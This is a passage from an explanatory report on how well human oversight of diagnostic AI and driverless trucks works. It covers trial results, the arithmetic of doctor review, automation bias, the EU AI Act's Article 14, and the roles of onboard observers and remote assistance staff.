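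Finding a cancer two years early can save a life, but some cancers would never have caused trouble, and treating them is needless. The European panel was optimistic that the extra cancers were worth finding, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Diagnostic Imaging also reported 27% fewer invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which supports the panel's view. The rise in sensitivity is not evidence either way, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

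Studies elsewhere have also found that AI support helps radiologists find more cancers. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for more tests when they had AI support, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The study was not a randomized trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

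None of this tests software working alone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of MASAI scans that went to a single radiologist at about 90%, so the software mostly replaced the second reader. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to doing so. Radiologists and software read the same mammograms, so no woman's result depended on the software alone. By itself, the software would have found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%).

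### Why accuracy can fall between test and clinic

In mammography, too, a lead in tests can disappear in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cited a review of sixteen studies that measured performance by AUC. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without it. In reader studies, where radiologists work through a prepared set of scans, the software scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But when researchers compared the software with radiologists' decisions in real screening programs, the two performed about equally. Radiologists in a reader study know that no patient depends on their answer, and the prepared set usually contains far more cancers than they are used to seeing.

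#### Selected cases and tidy histories

The *New England Journal of Medicine* picks cases because they are difficult and instructive, whereas MIRA's cases were biased toward easier ones. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their main diagnosis on leaving the hospital, so that the first day's data would be enough to reach the answer. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but it removed the patients whose first diagnosis was wrong. A system working alone would have to handle those patients, as well as people with two illnesses at once or with none of the eight on the list.

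The simulated patients were also unusually helpful. MIRA's patient model answered from a history that a doctor had already taken from the real person, organized and written down, which spared MIRA much of the difficulty of taking one. Ferber and colleagues pointed out that MIRA and the doctors all faced the same simulated patient. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much accuracy each would lose with a real patient. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol regarded MIRA's results as preliminary and remote from real medical practice.

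#### A different mix of patients

Software's results can mean something different in another clinic, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table applies the sensitivity (80.5%) and specificity (98.5%) from MASAI's AI group to 10,000 women in each of two settings. In the first, 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, about the rate in the trial. The second is a hypothetical clinic for women who have found a lump, where 100 in 1,000 have cancer.

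| Per 10,000 women | Screening | Clinic for women with a lump |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 80 | 1,000 |
| Cancers flagged | 64 | 805 |
| Healthy women flagged | 149 | 135 |
| Share of flagged women who have cancer | 30% | 86% |
| Cancers missed | 16 | 195 |
| Cleared women who have cancer | About 1 in 600 | About 1 in 46 |

At screening, most of the women flagged are healthy, so it would be wrong to treat anyone without further tests. In the clinic most of them have cancer, but an all-clear is much less reassuring. A health service might reasonably let a system with these figures clear women by itself at screening and refuse to let it do so in the clinic. (The figures belong to radiologists and software working together, and they would not stay exactly the same in practice, because a cancer large enough to feel is usually easier to see.)

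The *New England Journal of Medicine* cases are an extreme version of this problem. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues said they could not measure false positives. Such a benchmark would not penalize a system inclined to find a rare disease in everyone, but in a family practice that system would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies.

#### Uneven performance and uncertain answers

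An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But when Ferber and colleagues changed the simulated patient's sex in 80 cases, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.5. They also tested five other changes, such as an anxious patient or one who spoke only French. After they corrected for making six comparisons, the drop was no longer statistically significant, and they described MIRA's performance as stable. That description is too generous, because with only 80 cases a real drop of 10 points could easily fail the corrected test. The experiment leaves open whether changing the patient's sex affects MIRA's accuracy.

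Testing also requires a known right answer. For MIRA, this was the hospital's recorded diagnosis. One doctor reviewed 90 of the cases and confirmed every diagnosis, which suggests that few were plainly wrong. But no single test settles whether someone has pneumonia, and another doctor might have recorded something else. MIRA and both groups of doctors did comparatively badly on pneumonia and urinary infections. Those conditions may be harder to diagnose, or some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible readings of ambiguous cases.

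Cancer screening has a firmer standard for checking diagnoses, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer that a radiologist suspects. But women with clear scans don't get biopsies, so researchers learn of a missed cancer only when it is found later.

### Software that acts on its own diagnosis

An autonomous system also has to act on its diagnosis, and there is little evidence on how well AI does this. Ferber and colleagues built 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, to test whether MIRA would admit the right people to the hospital. It admitted all 38 who needed to stay, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Erring toward admission is sensible, though it could be a problem when a hospital has no free beds. By the rule of three, finding no missed admissions among 38 patients is compatible with missing up to 8% of those who need a bed.

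In a separate check, a doctor reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions or allergy errors, but 11 prescriptions had the wrong number in the dose. A pharmacist or nurse might catch such an error in a hospital, but an autonomous service would need another way to catch it. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with narrower jobs, such as compiling a patient's medication list, under a doctor's explicit review.

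Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel but had not given a start date as of October 2026. The patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same people independently. This would show whether the system still takes a history well when patients ramble or forget things. Measuring what happens when the software alone decides on treatment would require a different trial, in which researchers assign some patients to the software alone and others to ordinary care, then count the missed diagnoses, needless treatments and return visits in each group.

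Such a trial could be much smaller than an equivalent trial of trucks. If software treated 3,000 patients by itself and none came to serious harm through its mistakes, the rule of three would put the rate of such harm below about 1 in 1,000. A large group of clinics could enroll that many patients in months.

Follow-up takes longer, because a patient whose cancer the software missed may feel well for a year or more. MASAI's researchers finished enrolling women in 2022 and published the interval cancer results in 2026, and the software changed in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version MASAI used with a newer one. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The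 update mainly improved results on cancers radiologists were already finding, so a hospital that installs it cannot assume the software will miss fewer of the others.

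## When a doctor checks the machine's answer

Clinics that use diagnostic AI usually have a doctor check its answers before they take effect. The doctor can correct the software's mistakes, but doctors also overrule answers that were right. If the software makes few mistakes, doctors can add more errors than they remove.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*:

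error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, meaning the doctor corrects more answers than they make wrong. The table is for a hypothetical doctor who wrongly overrules 3% of correct answers.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the doctor catches | Error rate after review | Share of overrulings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5.85% | 41% |
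| 5% | 70% | 4.35% | 55% |
| 1% | 70% | 3.27% | 19% |

The doctor in the last two rows is equally skilled and careful in both, but reduces errors when checking the worse machine and adds them when checking the better one. If a hospital kept this doctor and upgraded its software from a 5% error rate to 1%, its overall error rate would fall from 4.35% to 3.27%. The hospital would probably be pleased, and might never notice that the software alone would have cut the rate to 1%.

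If *f* stays at 3%, review cannot help once the machine's error rate drops below about 2.9%, even if the doctor catches every error. At a 1% error rate, the doctor who catches 70% of errors would help only if they overruled fewer than about 1 in 140 correct answers.

One can think of the doctor as a test for machine errors, with sensitivity *c* and specificity 1 − *f*. Because machine errors are rare, most positives are false, as with any test for a rare condition. Telling doctors to be more skeptical works like lowering the test's threshold, so it tends to raise both *c* and *f*.

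The formula counts every error equally, but medical errors often differ in how much harm they do. If the doctor catches heart attacks the machine missed but orders unnecessary blood tests, review may be worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors. In the last row of the table, the errors caught would have to be a little over four times as harmful, on average, as the errors introduced for review to be worthwhile.

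The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but both could change as the machine improves. The errors that remain are probably harder to spot, which would lower *c*. But doctors might learn to trust a better machine and overrule it less, which would lower *f*. Only experiments can show the net effect.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

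The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about people using or checking a machine's advice.

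Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. But people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so by the formula they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

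Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because few experiments tested the AI by itself, so it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects. Those tests are needed to decide whether the AI needs a human. Results also varied widely between experiments, and many had nothing to do with medicine, so neither average can predict how review would work in a given clinic.

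The loss is not inevitable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would always add something. But if people misjudge how much their information overlaps with the AI's, then once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than the person does with its help.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

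Radiologists do seem to misjudge the overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They also gave the radiologists an AI's probabilities for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured how far each assessment was from the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

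The AI, a 2019 model, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI never had, brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to them. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they treated it as independent evidence even though its predictions were based on the same X-ray.

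As an example of the second mistake, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will count it as further support, and giving it full weight would raise the estimate to 79%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably go down. The real radiologists made this error when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their estimates, where correct use of its prediction would have lowered them.

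The radiologists had information that the AI lacked. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86%. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists improved, but many others got worse, so the average stayed flat.

### Doctors with chatbots

Doctors can question a chatbot and argue with it, which might make it easier to combine its opinion with their own. The first well-known trial was disappointing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and left the rest with conventional resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without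 it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

Later trials have found more favorable results when doctors work with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about how to care for a patient, again with or without GPT-4. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, describes a modest improvement from GPT-4 in such tasks. It adds that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained to use AI, or when the software is part of a structured way of working together.

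Some evidence also suggests that doctors can catch the machine's errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with or without help from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists caught most of these, and their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it.

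The trial shows that AMIE helps cardiologists, but it did not test AMIE alone, so it's unclear whether cardiologists improve on AMIE's answers. If the 6.5% were AMIE's whole error rate and the cardiologists corrected half of those errors, they would improve on AMIE as long as they changed fewer than 3.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. That seems achievable for a specialist with time to think. The newer trials therefore weaken the finding that chatbots barely help doctors, but they are much weaker evidence that a doctor improves on the best available machine.

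### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which lowers *c* in the formula. The most striking measurement of it comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment in detail.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

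| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

From these figures we can roughly calculate whether the readers would have been useful as reviewers. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20% of the right ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, their error rate would have been about 38%, so they would have done better to copy the software. The very experienced readers would have had an error rate of about 29%, almost the same as the software's.

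The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice in some ways. No hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and picking a neighboring point on the scale counted as an error even though it might not change the patient's care. But with 12 errors in 40 cases, the readers had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with software that is wrong once in 100 cases.

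*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar effect when software falsely marked aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the software and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, but it suggests that enough skill can protect against being misled by a false alarm.

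Warnings and explanations have done little to help doctors handle bad AI answers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer often stuck with their first diagnosis or changed to a worse one, and showing them the AI's reasoning did not help.

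Explanations may need feedback to be useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the experiments never learned whether they had been right. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone, but when they got explanations without feedback, the pair tended to do worse. Other differences between the experiments could be responsible, but the result makes sense, because a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not it is true, and people can learn to tell the difference only if they see the outcomes.

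Radiologists gave the AI too little weight in Agarwal's study, where they saw a list of probabilities, and far too much in Dratsch's, where they saw a single definite answer after ten correct ones in a row. This difference in presentation could explain much of the gap. If it does, the question of whether doctors trust AI too much has no general answer.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs some information that the machine lacks. Such information was the useful part of what the radiologists in Agarwal's study contributed, and a doctor who can talk to the patient may learn still more. A doctor who sees only the questionnaire the software processed can catch a misreading but not a symptom the patient left out. A busy doctor may also stop opening the patient's record and rely on the software's summary, and the review will then miss any fact the summary omits.

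Checking takes time. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, which would allow about 170 patients in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a clinic required 400 a day, each patient would get 72 seconds. In an interview quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies the use of algorithms in government, said that reviewers elsewhere are also often "on a tight schedule". Harder checks make the problem worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, notes that people defer to software more when its answers are harder to verify.

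The mammography and aneurysm experiments illustrate why the checking doctor's skill matters. Senior doctors are scarce, so a clinic with a growing queue will be tempted to give the checking to junior doctors, who are the most likely to accept a wrong answer from the machine.

Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the machine, and formal authority may not be enough. If accepting an answer takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification and a call to the patient, a doctor who is 40 cases behind will reject fewer answers. The software will then appear more accurate.

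Finally, a reviewer needs a reason to disagree. At a 1% error rate, a doctor who checks 100 cases a day will get about one wrong answer a day. After weeks of agreeing, the doctor reasonably expects the next answer to be right and finds it hard to keep looking closely. Incentives may also discourage disagreement, since doctors can blame the software if they accept a wrong answer but not if they overrule a correct one. Clinics could counter this by planting a few wrong answers among the real ones, withdrawing them before they reach a patient, and telling doctors afterwards which ones they missed. This would keep reviewers alert and also measure *c*.

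### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Some of these problems become smaller if the doctor does not check everything. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to use the radiologists and the AI, considering both accuracy and the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. When the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still without seeing the prediction.

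The formula helps explain why this works. Suppose the software with a 1% error rate can flag the 10% of cases where its answer is doubtful, and that it is wrong on 8% of those and about 0.2% of the rest. The doctor from the earlier table catches 70% of errors and wrongly overrules 3% of correct answers. If this doctor reviews only the doubtful cases, the overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.7%, whereas reviewing every case raises it to 3.27%.

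If doctors review only the cases the software flags as uncertain, it has to flag the ones it is likely to get wrong. No doctor will see a confident mistake in time, so a clinic would still want to check a sample of the confident answers afterwards. The MASAI trial was more cautious, because a radiologist still read every scan.

There is still little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those experiments (*g* = 0.22) was not statistically significant. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better where the two divided the labor, but warned that the association might not be causal.

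Another popular idea is to have doctors commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. This preserves an independent opinion and stops the software from steering where the doctor looks. But the doctor can still combine that opinion badly with the AI's. Some of Agarwal's radiologists assessed every patient first without the AI and then again with it, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

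*From Tool to Teammate* tested, in a randomized trial, a version of GPT-4 built specifically to collaborate with clinicians on a diagnosis, rather than leaving them to work out how to use a general chatbot. Clinics could also ask a second doctor to review cases where the first overrules the software, much as many breast-screening programs seek another opinion when two radiologists disagree. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the second doctor upholds 80% of the justified overrulings and 20% of the mistaken ones, the error rate would fall from 4.35% after the first doctor's review to about 2.8% after the second's. The second doctor would have to see only about 6% of the cases.

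### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put several of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include diagnostic software that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

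The article does not require a doctor to approve every diagnosis. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so reviewing diagnoses afterwards could be enough for some systems. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and usually two people must do so.

None of this is in force yet for diagnostic software. In July 2026, the EU amended the act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Medical devices are in the second group.

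The final rule could also be narrower than the current Article 14. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit the article's requirements for products whose safety laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2, 2027. Self-driving trucks are mostly outside Article 14 because the act leaves motor vehicles to separate legislation.

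The requirement about automation bias looks weak because, in the experiments, clinicians who knew that a system was unreliable still followed it. Awareness alone probably won't protect many patients. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, criticizes the act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in a morning. Another article requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on their workload.

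### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can do the overseeing. The false reassurance these rules give lets an agency adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be hard to defend, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

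Green's argument about governments also applies to medicine. Suppose a company has diagnostic software with a 10% error rate, which a regulator would never allow to act alone. The company promises that a doctor will review every answer, so the regulator approves the software. If the doctor catches 20% of the errors but wrongly overrules 3% of the correct answers, the review raises the error rate to 10.7%.

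Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the case was approved.

Defenders of review can reply that Green is too pessimistic about people. The cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations, and the most experienced readers were not misled by false aneurysms. Many of the discouraging experiments used participants who were new to the AI and never found out when it was wrong, whereas a doctor could work with the same software for years. An institution that approves software in advance also cannot notice that a later scan belongs to the wrong patient. If a regulator scrapped review because reviewers are imperfect, the software's flaws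 would remain and nobody would catch them.

This reply works against anyone who wants to abolish review, but Green only wants agencies to prove that it helps. That seems a fair demand, given how easily review can do harm, and meeting it would not take very much testing. If a doctor catches about 70% of errors, a clinic would need about 80 planted errors to estimate *c* to within 10 percentage points. If *f* is around 3%, estimating it to within one point would take about 1,100 answers known to be correct. If the clinic waited for 80 natural errors instead, it would need 8,000 cases from software that is wrong 1% of the time, and someone would still have to find the errors the doctor missed.

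## When a person stands by: onboard observers and remote staff

A doctor who reviews software's answers has work to do in every case, but a person on standby does nothing until the machine gets into trouble, and then has to act fast. That person may be an observer in the cab of an automated truck or someone in a distant office who responds when a truck signals for help. An observer usually has too little time to be a reliable backup. Remote staff have more time, because the truck is supposed to reach safety without them, but many trucks may need them at once.

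### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on a person to stand by is in *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operators keep the rest, including the rare and confusing situations. The operators also lose practice, because the machine now does the easy work that kept up their skills.

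Bainbridge described how that loss of practice affects plant operators. Experienced operators can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. After watching a machine do the job for long enough, an expert may perform like a beginner. And because the machine hands over control when something has gone wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment.

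The operator also lacks context. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A trucker who looks up from a book has no such feel for the traffic and may not know there is a car in the next lane.

These problems may not show up at first, because the people who initially monitor an automated system learned to do the job by hand, but their successors will not have those skills. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators hardly ever get to practice on a real failure. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

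Bainbridge also described cases where nobody needs to stand by. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers can't provide one, they should not build a plant whose failure would cause unacceptable losses. The same reasoning applies to Level 4 trucks when they pull onto the shoulder unaided. Bainbridge's ironies are therefore a strong objection to Level 3 trucks, and a weaker one to Level 4 trucks that really can handle failures without a person.

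### Attention and takeover times

People on standby have to notice a problem before they can act. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The drive from Dallas to Houston takes nearly four hours at 65 miles an hour. A highway is more interesting than the displays in Mackworth's experiments, so the limit may not carry over exactly, but a driver's attention can still lapse. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

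Making people keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, but someone then has to notice if it fails.

Even with a working alarm, taking over takes time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, collected measurements of how long drivers needed after a car asked them to take control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* separated the time drivers took to press the takeover button from the time they then took to regain control of the car. The table shows how far a truck would travel in these times:

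| Measurement | Seconds | Feet traveled at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 | 109 |
| Average of 520 cases in the research literature | 2.72 | 259 |
| Average in the slowest study | 19.79 | 1,887 |
| Pressing the button, average of 540 takeovers | 3.12 | 297 |
| Pressing the button and regaining control, average of the same 540 | 7.01 | 668 |

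The manufacturers' drivers were probably fast because they were trained testers who were already watching the road. The last row matters most for safety, because a driver who has pressed a button but not yet steadied the vehicle isn't much help. In those seven seconds, a truck travels farther than the 525 feet it needs to stop. One driver in that experiment needed 21 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. These figures may be optimistic, because people in an experiment expect something to happen.

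A system can compensate by giving more warning. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Aurora's first trucks could detect objects more than 400 yards away, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. At highway speed, a truck covers 400 yards in under 13 seconds. The new trucks' sensors reach up to a kilometer, or about 34 seconds of travel, but to give that much warning the truck would have to recognize the danger at the limit of that range. Longer range also doesn't help with failures that come without warning, such as a burst tire.

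Some cars on the road give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their automation could not handle. The cars alerted the driver to take over about half a second before they left their lane, which was too late for anyone who had waited for the alert.

### Aurora's observer

When Aurora opened its driverless service in spring 2025, the trucks had no safety driver, though an observer rode in the back on some trips. The truck maker Paccar then asked for a person in the driver's seat because its trucks contained certain prototype parts, and Aurora agreed. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2025), said the company was confident that the trucks could operate safely without this person, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind its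 safety case. The observer would move to the front seat but would not operate the truck, even to pull over.

It is hard to see how this arrangement made the prototype parts safer. If one failed at 65 miles an hour, an observer who never touched the controls could not prevent a crash. The observer could report a strange noise, put out warning triangles or talk to the police, but could do most of that from the back seat. Perhaps Paccar expected a trucker behind the wheel to grab it in an emergency, whatever the job description said. That would be reasonable, but it would make the observer an unofficial backup driver, with the same problems of attention and delay as an official one.

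Aurora told Overdrive, for *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), that its observers did not have to follow the limits on driving time because the software did all the driving. The route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is more than 1,000 miles, which takes over 15 hours at 65 miles an hour, and federal rules normally limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving. The exemption makes sense if the observer is a passenger, but if anyone is counting on the observer to take the wheel, it allows a tired person to do so after a longer day than the law would permit an ordinary driver.

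Aurora ended the arrangement by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International, and arranging to fit its own equipment to them. TTNews reported that Aurora's finance chief said there was no co-development partnership for these trucks. Urmson told investors that the purchase was a way to "take timing into our own hands", according to Trucking Dive (2025). The new trucks entered service in July 2026 without an observer. A roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back on longer routes, but Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reported that this person is not there to handle the truck or watch how it performs.

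The specialist has a clearer purpose than the observer did. Someone who can deal with a blown tire is useful even after ten dull hours, because the truck has already stopped by the time they are needed. The prototype parts were no longer an issue once Aurora changed the truck, so the observer's departure isn't evidence that Paccar's concern was mistaken.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

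When the cab is empty, the people on standby work in offices. In remote driving, they steer, brake and accelerate over a video link. In remote assistance, they only advise, and the ADS determines whether and how to act on their advice. For example, a truck that meets an unusual road closure might send a request for help, and a specialist might suggest a way around. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Gerardo Interiano (2026) compared this to the advice dispatchers give human truckers.

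Interiano, an Aurora executive, was answering questions that Senator Edward Markey sent to seven companies in February 2026. The table is based on the companies' replies and on the later report from Markey's office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the office.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff sit | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
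|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 (worst case 500) |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to the office, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
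| Zoox | No | United States | Worst case 333 |

Waymo said that it had never used its tool outside training.

Latency matters much more for driving than for advice. Markey's report cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a truck at 65 miles an hour covers 29 feet, while a car at Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour covers about 4. When staff in the Philippines give advice, the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds they need to look at the scene and answer. The report therefore seems to exaggerate the problem of distance, although its objection that half of Waymo's remote staff need only a Philippine driver's license is more reasonable.

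None of the companies told Markey how often their vehicles ask for help, and none gave a ratio of vehicles to staff. Waymo's letter allowed a rough estimate of 43 cars per agent, based on about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging. Agents wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. They answer a question within seconds and then return to the pool, and Waymo said that its cars usually resolve the question themselves before an agent replies.

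This arrangement avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the agent needs to pay attention only when a request comes in. Fatigue can still be a problem. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

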